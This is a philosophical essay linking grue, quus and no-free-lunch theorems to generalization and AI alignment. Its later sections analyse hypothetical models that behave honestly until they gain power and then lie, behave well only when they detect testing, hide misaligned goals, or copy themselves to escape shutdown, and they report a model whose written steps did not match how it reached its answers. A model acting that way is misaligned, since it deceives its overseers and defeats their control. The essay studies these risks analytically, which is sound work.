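A measure of similarity involves the same choice. Suppose the distance between two emeralds is 0 if the same basic colour word applies to both and 1 otherwise. The distance between an early green emerald and a late green one is then 0 in English and 1 in a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen". The disagreement disappears if we translate the distances along with the words. Methods that copy the nearest training example need such a measure, and *Five Philosophy Papers Everyone Should Read*, a 2026 blog post about machine learning,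 points out that choosing one always depends partly on theory.

So a change of vocabulary alone does not create a shift or change a prediction. Norton compares it to a change of units. An object 1 inch long is also 2.54 centimetres long, and the two measurements do not conflict. If people translated all of science into grue-like terms, including the descriptions of every instrument that measures colour, we would have good reason to think the two versions described the same facts. "All emeralds are green" in one version and "all emeralds are grue" in the other would then predict the same observations, whereas a real disagreement requires different predictions.

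A choice of description can still lead to different expectations if people treat it as neutral. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, gives an example with two emeralds, each either green or blue. Someone who knows nothing about them might give equal probability to three possibilities, namely that both are green, that both are blue and that there is one of each. The last possibility covers two sequences, green then blue and blue then green, so each of those gets 1/6. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green too is

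$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/6}=\frac23.$$

Now let an emerald be grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second, and bleen if it is blue and observed first, or green and observed second. Someone equally ignorant might give equal probability to two grue emeralds, two bleen ones and one of each. Then "green then blue" has probability 1/3, because both emeralds are grue, and "green then green" has probability 1/6. After a first green emerald, the probability that the second is green is only 1/3.

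An observer who gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4 favours neither vocabulary but learns nothing, because the probability that the second emerald is green is then 1/2 whatever the colour of the first. Neth connects this result with machine learning's No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm has higher expected accuracy than any other if every possibility is equally likely. To learn anything, an observer has to favour some patterns over others.

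### Proposed solutions

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a predicate is better entrenched if people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, in more of their past predictions. When two hypotheses conflict but fit the evidence equally well, Goodman chooses the one with the better-entrenched predicate. He therefore chooses "green" over "grue", which people have not used in past predictions.

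Sober objects in *No Model, No Inference* that the popularity of a word is no evidence about emeralds. Facts about what people have said are facts about the past, and he argues that such facts cannot by themselves favour one prediction over another. Goodman could reply that Sober asks for too much. In Goodman's view, rules of inference, including the rules of logic, are justified only by their fit with the inferences people accept. Even if that is right, entrenchment offers little help with neural networks, because a network may rely on patterns that no person has ever named or used in a prediction.

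Others have looked for the difference in the world. W. V. Quine held that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. He thought evolution explains why people notice the right similarities, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions were more likely to survive. But if $t$ is still to come, all our ancestors lived before it, so creatures that expected things to stay grue would have made the same successful predictions as creatures that expected them to stay green. Expecting grue might have required an internal clock, which could have been a handicap, but that would only explain why we expect green, without showing that we are right to.

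David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and he also used naturalness to interpret minds. In a passage quoted in Neth's *Random Emeralds*, Lewis holds that principles of charity "impute a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue". This makes naturalness relevant to goal attribution as well as to prediction. But it is hard to find out which properties are natural. By Norton's argument, we can't identify them by looking at the properties that figure in successful science, because in a fully translated science grue would appear where green appears in ours.

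Sober's treatment uses Bayes' rule. Let $E$ be the evidence that every emerald examined before $t$ was green. Both hypotheses imply $E$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid E)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

Each new green emerald makes both hypotheses more probable by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however many are observed. Any preference for green must therefore come from the prior probabilities.

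Sober adds that evidence can support a generalization without supporting a prediction about the next case. Suppose someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green. We take out 250 balls without putting them back, and all are green. This makes it more probable that the urn held only green balls, because only 750 balls could still be red. Yet the chance that the next ball is green is still one half. (In Sober's version, each ball goes back into the urn before the next draw. That would raise the chance of green to about 60%, because the draws would then be evidence about the balls still in the urn.) Similarly, a clean safety test could make "this system never misbehaves" more probable by eliminating some of the inputs on which the system might have misbehaved, without making misbehaviour on the next input any less likely.

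The colours of past emeralds support a prediction about later ones only if the two are correlated. We might assume, for example, that all emeralds share a microstructure and that it determines their colour. Sober concludes that evidence favours green over grue only given some such empirical assumption that goes beyond past observations. The natural objection is that the same riddle arises for the assumption, since it is itself a generalization about future emeralds and our evidence for it fits a grue-like rival equally well. Sober accepts that we can't avoid such assumptions, and thinks it is futile to look for a solution without them.

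In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to justify a low prior for grue by assuming that the emeralds are a random sample, so that they are equally likely to appear in any order, and that whether an emerald is green is probabilistically independent of when it is observed. Suppose there will be ten observations, and "all grue" means that the first five emeralds will be green and the last five blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can appear in 252 equally probable orders, so the probability of "all grue" is at most 1 in 252. With 50 observations and the change still after the fifth, it is at most 1 in 2,118,760. This limit does not apply to "all green", because emeralds of a single colour can produce only one colour sequence. Neth argues that the same reasoning cannot be turned against green, because under random sampling, whether an emerald is grue is not independent of when it is observed.

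This is a good reason to reject grue when the sampling is random. But under a distribution shift, the sampling is not random throughout. In an example Neth gives, green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and tend to lie nearer the surface, so miners find the green ones first. A long run of green is then weak evidence about the colour of deeper emeralds. Similarly, if developers test a system on easy tasks before giving it harder ones, Neth's argument does not show that its behaviour is unlikely to change.

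Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni applied statistical learning theory to the problem in *Reliable Reasoning*. If a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a learner can generalize reliably by picking the rule that best fits its data. With enough data, that rule will do nearly as well on new inputs as the best rule in the class. This explains why some restriction on hypotheses is necessary, but it gives no reason to prefer green to grue. The class containing "all green" and "all blue" has a VC dimension of 1, and so does the class containing "all grue" and "all bleen". The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the distribution that supplied the data, and on those inputs "all green" and "all grue" are both perfectly accurate.

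### Useful features that people do not recognize

All these solutions assume that green is the right property to project and grue is the wrong one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) asks whether people's sense of which properties to project is always the best guide.

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a network err. In one case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even into giving the same wrong label. This would be surprising if each network had picked up its own accidental quirks from its training images, which is how many researchers at first explained such errors.

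Buckner relies on 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks only on adversarial images, and the networks did well on new, unaltered images. They also took ordinary training images and removed the features that tiny changes can easily disrupt. Networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on normal images. The fragile features must therefore carry information about what is in a picture, even though people do not recognize them.

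These features are not natural by Quine's standard, since evolution has not equipped people to notice them. They are still projectible, in that they predict the right labels for new images. Buckner suggests that such features may help explain why networks outperform people at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. If so, we could lose real knowledge by limiting networks to properties that people find natural.

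However, predictive success does not show that a feature belongs to the thing being studied. Buckner introduces a third category between signal and noise, the artifact. A lens flare in a photograph gives reliable information about where the light came from, but it is partly a product of the lens, not an object in the scene. A network's features could similarly be products of its own processing. Buckner proposes checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether knowing about it helps people change outcomes as well as predict them. With these checks, researchers use new evidence, rather than a pattern's familiarity, to decide whether to trust it.

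Adversarial examples differ from grue because anyone can alter an image today so that its visible shape suggests one label and its fragile features another, whereas nobody can find an emerald before $t$ that is green but not grue. In this respect, the panda is like CoinRun's moved coin, and the failure is ordinary OOD risk. Even a list of the network's outputs for every possible image would not answer Buckner's question about which features science should rely on, because that question is about the world and what people want from their categories, not about how the network will behave.

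### What OOD theory already contains

The impossibility theorem about odd and even points has the same structure as the grue argument, with the odd points in place of the emeralds examined before $t$ and the even points in place of the later ones. The theorem also adds to Goodman's argument a lower bound on any algorithm's worst-case error. The statistical view is right about grue as far as predictions are concerned.

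Grue also does not support the stronger forms of the in-principle view. One look at an emerald after $t$ would decide between green and grue. Testers of a trained network may not even need to wait, because if its behaviour depends on a date in its input, they can enter a later date. A harder case takes the word "examined" in Goodman's definition literally. In this case, a network behaves as intended on every input in the test set and differently on all others. No result from that test set would reveal this, but one new input would, and the network's complete behaviour would show it in full.

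OOD theory gives no reason to choose one class of rules, one measure of similarity or one set of details to ignore over another. Its guarantees apply only after someone has made those choices. Goodman's symmetry argument shows that the form of a hypothesis cannot justify them, and Sober's calculation shows that more data of the same kind cannot either. Machine learning researchers had already learned much the same thing from the No Free Lunch theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal to reduce alignment to generalization therefore still needs assumptions about which cases are alike, and the evidence for those assumptions has to come from somewhere other than the system's test scores.

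## Kripke's quus: which rule a system is following

Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), looks similar to Goodman's, but Kripke meant it as a puzzle that no further observation could settle. He drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work without claiming to reproduce Wittgenstein's views exactly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes a description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

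### The argument

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean quaddition, or quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, the person should answer 5 to keep using the word as before. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125, but doubts whether the person used "plus" to mean addition.

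Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy. But it is not logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. One candidate is the method they learned, such as counting out two piles of marbles and then counting the combined pile. But they have counted only finitely many piles, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" they meant something that differs from counting when a pile has 57 or more marbles. Any rule for interpreting "count" raises the same question.

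In Goodman's puzzle, people lack information about later emeralds. Kripke's sceptic grants a full record of the person and still asks which fact in it makes it true that the person means plus. A green emerald first examined after $t$ refutes "all emeralds are grue", but the answer 125 does not refute "this person means quus", because someone who means quus can make a mistake. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Paul Boghossian and others take the argument to be about which facts exist, not about what anyone can know.

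### The reply from dispositions

The most widely discussed reply is that to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums. If asked for 68 + 57 earlier, the person would have said 125, whereas someone who meant quus would normally have said 5. This reply resembles the statistical view because it turns the question of which rule people follow into a question about what they would do in untested cases. Kripke had three objections to it.

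One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so they would give no answer. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and the person's dispositions then fit both rules. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though no glass could get there intact. A person might likewise be disposed to give sums for numbers they will never reach. Boghossian answered that a glass could break there without any change in its physical nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Being able to add them with such a brain would not show that the person has that disposition now, just as being able to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it would not make them a potential world champion.

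Dispositions also include errors. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means a function like addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober and clear-headed. He also required that the share of those answers that differ from the sum should tend towards zero as people face more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that a clear-headed person who reliably gives sums might mean some quus-like function and reliably get it wrong. To exclude that possibility, Warren would apparently have to define normal conditions in a way that assumes people mean addition.

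Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition is a fact about what someone *will* answer, while meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what they *should* answer if they want to stick to their past meaning. Most philosophers accept that a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses, but many deny that its meaning alone obliges anyone to do anything.

The objection about finite dispositions matters little in practice for AI, because if two rules differ only on inputs too long for a system to process, the system behaves the same under either. The objection about errors matters more, because the definition of goal misgeneralization distinguishes an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its competence. Even a list of everything an agent would do may not be enough to tell these two agents apart, since, as Smith's sums show, the same list can describe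 a poor performance of one task or a perfect performance of another.

### Simplicity, function and communal practice

Kripke argued that we can't answer the sceptic by saying that the person means plus because plus is the simplest rule that fits. In his view, simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what the person means only if there is a fact about what they mean, and the sceptic denies that there is one. People also seem to know what they mean without comparing theories of their own past behaviour.

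David Lewis holds that naturalness, which is something like simplicity, partly determines what people mean. People mean the most natural of the candidates that fit their use of a word, and quaddition is less natural than addition because it treats different cases differently. Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties like green and functions like addition. If a system's complete behaviour fit two goals, Lewis's proposal could still give a definite answer about which goal it had, but the answer would come from a principle of interpretation, not from any new finding about the system.

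Ruth Millikan appealed to biological function. A heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today thanks to earlier hearts that pumped it. Millikan argued that a creature can also have the function of following a rule it sometimes breaks. A male hoverfly, for example, intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. He may miss, but his ancestors reproduced because they followed that rule. The sceptic can point out that those ancestors met only finitely many females, so a quus-like rule fits their successes too. Millikan answers that exceptions for cases that never arose do not help explain those successes.

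This account allows for errors, and it has a counterpart in AI, since training also shapes a network according to its past successes. But Kripke concluded that a machine's standard of correctness comes from outside it. When an adding machine's gears slip, the machine still does what its gears make it do, and its answer counts as wrong only because its designer intended a different one.

Kripke's own solution relies on a community rather than a fact inside the speaker. On his account, other people may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes look like ordinary slips, unlike the answer 5. This way of talking is useful because it helps a customer who wants five apples find a grocer who counts the same way. *Machines of Meaning* (2024), which discusses language technology, also looks to social norms for a solution.

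Some philosophers think communal practice can support real facts about rules. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, imagines creatures who act together and teach one another. When two of them classify something differently, they take it as a sign that at least one of them is not working properly. Pettit argues that such practices would let them follow a rule and recognize mistakes without being able to define the rule. But a community has also given only finitely many answers, so the sceptic can ask which rule the whole community follows.

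Communal practice sets a standard for an AI system's answers but does not show how the system will behave. Barman and colleagues point out that other speakers keep correcting a person, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that communal practice determines which answers count as correct but does not explain what ability produces them.

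### Chomsky's reply

Kripke's argument bears directly on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which explains speech by attributing unconscious rules to speakers. In *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, McNally and McNally quote Chomsky's remark that Kripke's challenge was the most interesting general criticism of his programme.

In one of his best-known replies to philosophical critics, Chomsky argues that evidence underdetermines theories in every science and that linguistics is no worse off. *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics* (Cain, 2005) reports this as a reply to W. V. Quine, who had argued that different grammars can fit everything a child says and is disposed to say. Against Kripke, according to Cain, Chomsky mostly attacked the communal solution. For instance, he argued that visitors who say "he went to symphony" are following rules even though we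 would not speak that way.

But Chomsky's answer to Kripke included a similar thought. Scholz, in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*, quotes his claim that statements about a speaker's internal language are true or false in much the same way as statements about the chemical structure of benzene. Chomsky also held that the rules of this language describe a speaker without implying anything about what the speaker ought to do. His answer is an early form of the statistical view. It treats quus as one more hypothesis that fits a finite sample, which linguists can assess as chemists assess odd theories of benzene, by collecting evidence and looking for the best explanation.

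Cain objects that Quine, like Kripke's sceptic, was claiming that there is no fact about which rules the speaker has, not that we lack enough evidence to identify them. McNally and McNally defend the Wittgensteinian side with an example. Suppose someone has always put English verbs before their objects, then says "I the book to John gave" and insists that this continues the old pattern. We could say that they have broken their rule, or that their rule always made an exception for sentences about books. All the earlier evidence supports the ordinary rule and the rule with the exception equally well.

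This example alone does not refute Chomsky, who already accepted that evidence underdetermines theories. Scholz's objection is stronger. A chemist can say that a claim about benzene is true because of how its atoms are arranged. Chomsky says that a speaker may use one grammar and not another even when both generate the same sentences, but he does not explain what it means to use a grammar.

Quine describes two groups of Danish children who learn English from different grammar books, one of them traditional. Each group consults its own book to build sentences. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, yet it is a plain fact which one each group uses. Native speakers consult no book, so a linguist has to say what takes its place. Cain proposes the causal workings of the part of the brain that handles language, and sets aside Kripke's more radical doubt, arguing that it would be a problem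 for everyone. Causal workings are easier to investigate in a neural network, because researchers can record every weight and internal state.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Suppose researchers train a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 68 + 57 gives 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and a computer can check them all in moments.

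If the training data contain only the 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57, they fit both modular addition and a quus-like rule that gives 5 for every other pair. No total in these data exceeds 112, so the data do not even show that answers start again from 0 at 113. But the two rules disagree on 9,413 of the remaining 9,520 pairs, so testing just one of the remaining pairs would probably tell them apart. A subtler rival might differ from addition on only one pair. Testing 3,000 randomly chosen pairs would miss that difference about 77% of the time, but testing all 12,769 would find it. The objection about finite dispositions does not apply, because the network cannot receive numbers larger than those tested.

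Now suppose the full check finds that the network answers 5 to 68 + 57 and gives the correct sum for every other pair. We then know what it will output in future, but we can describe it either as adding with one mistake or as computing, without error, a function that differs from addition for one pair. The designers will call the 5 a mistake because they wanted sums. But if a typing error put that 5 into the training data, the answer matches the training labels and not the designers' intentions. We can't determine from the list of outputs which of these standards to use.

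Even if a network gets every pair right, its outputs don't determine what its symbols stand for. Suppose we read each numeral as standing for twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then "68" stands for 23, "57" for 1 and the answer "12" for 24, and 23 + 1 = 24. All 12,769 answers are correct on this reading too, and the same is true if we multiply by any other whole number from 1 to 112. The outputs fit all these readings equally well, so we prefer the usual one only because of how people use numerals.

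The outputs also don't determine which procedure the network uses. It might have memorized 12,769 separate answers, or it might calculate each one. Researchers can investigate this by examining the network's weights and internal activity.

The statistical view is therefore right about this network's behaviour, since the full check leaves no doubt about what it will do. We still need evidence from inside the network to determine its procedure, and we have to decide which human purposes and practices set the standard for what counts as an error and what its symbols mean.

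### Experiments on language models

Nobody can list every sum a language model might receive, so Barman and colleagues tested whether models that add numbers of familiar length well can also add longer ones. They reason that a model that has learned the rule for addition should handle longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually, while one that has learned only the regularities of its training data should fail abruptly.

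Researchers trained six language models further on addition, then tested each on numbers up to four digits longer than any in that training. The table shows the percentage of sums that three of these models got exactly right.

| Model | Method | Longest training numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | Ordinary text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
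| SmolLM-135M | Column decoder | 6 digits | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Added number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Abacus | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | Ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | Added number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

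Barman and colleagues tried six remedies. The column decoder handles numbers digit by digit, outside the model's usual text system. The added features give the model numerical information alongside the text. Abacus marks each digit's position, so that units line up with units and tens with tens. The researchers tested the other three remedies on a different task, judging whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They stated the procedure in the prompt, trained models on the intermediate steps, and changed a scoring function inside the network. Stating the procedure helped on short and medium sequences, and training on the steps let models handle longer ones, but accuracy still collapsed eventually.

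Better internal information did not solve the problem either. With the added number features, the researchers could read the last digit of a sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%. The model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in its training data.

A separate experiment tested abstraction in ten models, using 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write the general formula $(a-b-c)d$ and then apply what it had written to a matching problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas.

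When the largest quantity in each new problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% when it solved these problems directly from the same values, so its main difficulty was probably arithmetic with long numbers rather than abstraction.

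To test recursion, the repeated application of a procedure to its own results, the researchers gave models a method for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 for every digit of the running result and then gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it must have reached that answer in some other way.

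We can explain these failures without Kripke. The researchers knew the right answers, changed the inputs and measured how far accuracy fell, which is how people study ordinary OOD risk. When Barman and colleagues consider the reply from dispositions, they raise a question about distribution shift by asking what justifies assuming that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. The partial success of Abacus also fits the statistical view, since Abacus supplies an inductive bias that helps the model generalize from a finite set of examples.

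Nothing about accuracy follows from Kripke's argument, although Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer sums. Kripke's sceptic would have the same doubts about a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. A collapse also does not show that a system means something other than addition. Most people cannot add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and we do not conclude that they mean quus. A sudden collapse could reflect either a missing procedure or difficulty with long numerals. Which it reflects is an empirical question, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the two.

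The tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning in the abstraction and recursion tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The mismatch between Qwen3-32B's written steps and its correct sums is still a useful warning about attributing goals to models, because neither a correct answer nor the model's account of its work showed which procedure had produced the answer.

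## Whether infinitely many fitting rules make misalignment likely

Goodman and Kripke asked what rules out hypotheses like grue and quus, not whether those hypotheses are probable. In a January 2025 article for *Scientific American*, Arvan used the same kind of example to argue that misaligned AI is likely and that safety researchers "are attempting the impossible". The article is a short version of a paper in *AI & Society*.

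### Arvan's argument

Arvan compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. The two functions give the same answers until that moment. We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. People can give a language model any prompt they can think of and put it in countless situations, so the number of functions it could have learned is practically infinite.
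2. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny share of those situations, whether they study its outputs or its internal activity.
3. For any aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit equally well.
4. Evidence that fits two functions equally well cannot show which one the model has learned.
5. So nobody can know whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves.
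6. Since the misaligned functions that fit always vastly outnumber the aligned ones, misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

Arvan makes the first five steps in the article and draws the conclusion about probability in the academic paper.

In the first step, Arvan calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large", but it is finite, because a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list and accepts only so many at a time. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The exaggeration is harmless because nobody could test more than a negligible share of that many prompts.

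Arvan's best example of an untested situation is a language model having power over humanity. No model has ever had such power, so researchers have never tested what one would do with it. They can only simulate the situation and hope that the results carry over. In statistical terms, gaining real power would be a distribution shift to inputs that had no chance of appearing in the tests.

No AI system gained power over humanity on January 1, 2026, so that rival to honesty has been ruled out. But anyone can replace it with a rule that switches on January 1, 2027, and replace that one when its date passes. Testers can rule out some of these rivals early by putting a later date in the prompt. A rule without a date, such as "tell the truth until I gain power", is harder to test, because simulating a gain of power helps only if the model responds as it would to the real thing.

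Two papers from 2026 support the claim that nobody can know a model is aligned, if "know" means "prove". *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* proves that when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), good behaviour in a finite set of tests does not single out one underlying disposition. A model that always complies can produce the same results as one that complies only when tested.

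*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds a limit on computation, citing a proof by Agarwal about checking whether a system has some non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. This check is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This limit is not a form of underdetermination, because a fixed network's weights determine its output for each input, however long the outputs take to compute. Neither result makes misalignment likely, and the paper allows that people may be able to verify restricted systems or particular properties.

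### People, medicines and bridges

The record of a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years fits the rule "it holds until next Tuesday" as well as the rule "it holds". Similarly, a drug that has harmed none of its first 10,000 patients may harm everyone from the 10,001st onwards, and a colleague who has been honest for decades may be honest only until enough money is at stake. If evidence that fits two rules equally well gave us no reason to trust a language model, it would give us no reason to trust the bridge, the drug or the colleague either, but we do have good reason to cross most bridges.

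Arvan accepts the comparison in the case of people, and says we get acceptable behaviour from one another through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct those who misbehave. This explanation doesn't extend to bridges, which can't respond to incentives. Engineers trust a bridge because, in addition to its own record, they know how steel behaves under load and have watched many similar structures age. Where they expect a change, as with corrosion or metal fatigue, they inspect for it.

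Arvan also gives a reason to think that language models differ from bridges. Models can reason strategically and tell when people are testing them, and the best way to pursue a misaligned goal is to hide it. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about a model, which may behave well because it is being tested, than about a bridge, which does not change when it is inspected.

That difference is important, but it depends on whether training produces models with hidden goals and the skill to conceal them, not on how many functions fit the data. A safety researcher could believe this without knowing Goodman's work, and would support it with experiments.

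### Social controls

Arvan's remedy faces the same difficulty as the safety tests it would replace. If a model has behaved well whenever misbehaviour would have led its operators to shut it down, its record fits both "responds to the threat of shutdown" and "responds to the threat of shutdown until January 1, 2027". If no finite record can favour the first rule over the second, nobody can know that deterrence will work. Nor could they know whether a model has been corrected after misbehaving, since infinitely many misaligned functions would also fit its improved behaviour.

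Someone could defend Arvan by pointing out that some controls work whatever a system's goals are. Cutting the power, for example, stops honest and dishonest models alike. This is a good reason to have such controls, but we still have to predict that the switch will work and that the model has not copied itself elsewhere. Each prediction goes beyond past observations, and rival predictions fit those observations equally well. If engineering knowledge can justify the prediction about the switch, then two hypotheses can fit the same observations without being equally credible. The same may be true of hypotheses about the model.

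The remedy also fits poorly with Arvan's main example, a model that lies only after it has gained power over humanity. Such a model would start misbehaving when police and armies could no longer punish it.

### Number and probability

Infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability, so we can't infer how probable the fitting functions are from how many there are, as the last step of the argument requires. Suppose we give a probability of 0.5% to the hypothesis that a model will start lying next month, 0.25% to the month after, 0.125% to the month after that, and so on. The probabilities of these infinitely many hypotheses add up to 1%, which leaves 99% for the hypothesis that the model never starts lying.

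Infinitely many harmless functions fit the evidence as well as the misaligned ones do. For example, a model might tell the truth until some date and then tell it in rhyme or in Portuguese. Since both sets are infinite, counting alone gives no ratio of misaligned to harmless functions.

Training does not select at random from the functions that fit a model's past answers. If we limit the length of prompts and answers, there are finitely many such functions. For any new prompt, most of them give gibberish, because far more strings of tokens are gibberish than are sentences. If every fitting function were equally probable, we should therefore expect a chatbot to fail at the next new question, but chatbots routinely answer new questions in coherent sentences.

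### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a good record should reassure us. Suppose a model is either always honest or honest until some switch, and we initially give the second possibility a probability $p$. Let $s$ be the chance that a model with such a switch would have stayed honest throughout the period we observed. After a clean record, the probability that the model has the switch is

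$$\frac{p\,s}{(1-p)+p\,s}.$$

Let $p$ be 1%. Suppose the switch is equally likely to come at the start of any of the next 100 months. After 90 clean months, only 10 possible dates remain, so $s$ is 0.1 and the probability falls to 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1%. If the switch instead depends on a condition that has never arisen, such as having power over humanity, a model with the switch was certain to have a clean record, so $s$ is 1 and the probability stays at 1%, however long we wait.

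The table adds two cases between these extremes.

| What triggers the switch | Probability of a switch after 90 clean months | Chance that the model starts lying in month 91 |
|---|---|---|
| A date within 100 months | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| A date within 10,000 months | 0.99% | 0.0001% |
| A condition that arises in 1% of months | 0.41% | 0.004% |
| A condition that has not arisen | 1% | 1% if it arises, otherwise 0% |

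In the first row, the chance of a switch is about the same in month 91 as in month 1, as with the next ball from Sober's urn.

The second row shows what happens to Arvan's later-dated successors. Spreading the same 1% over more dates makes the record less informative, but it also leaves less probability for each date. Even if there are infinitely many dates, their probabilities must add up to the same fixed total. If we wait long enough, the probability that remains for later dates becomes as small as we like, although this could take longer than anyone can wait.

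Arvan is right that more evidence of the same kind doesn't help with the untested condition. But the calculation does not make misalignment probable. It leaves the probability where it started, whether that was 1% or 50%. The probability of misalignment therefore depends on that starting point and on whether anyone can test the condition. The doubt is still about OOD risk, because a complete record of the model's behaviour would include what it does when it has power.

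### No-free-lunch theorems

A starting probability for a learned rule should reflect how the model learned it. The no-free-lunch theorems appear to imply that learning gives no reason to favour one fitting rule over another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains two versions. In one, proved by David Wolpert in 1996, every learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no cases right on average if all possible patterns of answers are equally likely. In the other, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

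A small example shows the reasoning behind Wolpert's theorem. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answer for every input except two. The missing answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If these are equally likely, any pair of predictions gets both answers right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. The learner therefore averages one right answer out of two, whatever it does and whatever it has seen.

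If every function that fits the evidence were equally likely, a model that had told the truth in a million tests would still have a 50% chance of lying in the next one. The argument that misalignment is probable because misaligned functions are numerous depends on this premise.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the premise is false for real problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. That program is short if the data has a pattern and about as long as the data itself if the data is random. Almost all possible data is random in this sense. Fewer than two in $10^{30}$ strings of ones and zeros can be shortened by 100 digits or more. Assuming that all possible data is equally likely therefore means assuming that there is almost certainly no pattern to learn.

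To check whether real data is like that, they used trained networks to compress the labels. A compressed network, stored with the information needed to correct its mistakes, can replace a full list of the correct labels. For two standard collections of labelled photographs and most of the tables of data they tried, this took much less space than the full list, so the labels could not plausibly have been drawn at random.

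Networks are also biased toward patterns of this kind. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was far more likely to continue a sequence of numbers in a way that a short formula could generate, and larger versions had a stronger bias. Even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, had this bias. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables about flight delays and advertising clicks into pictures and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned to predict the right labels, although the pictures had no meaningful shapes.

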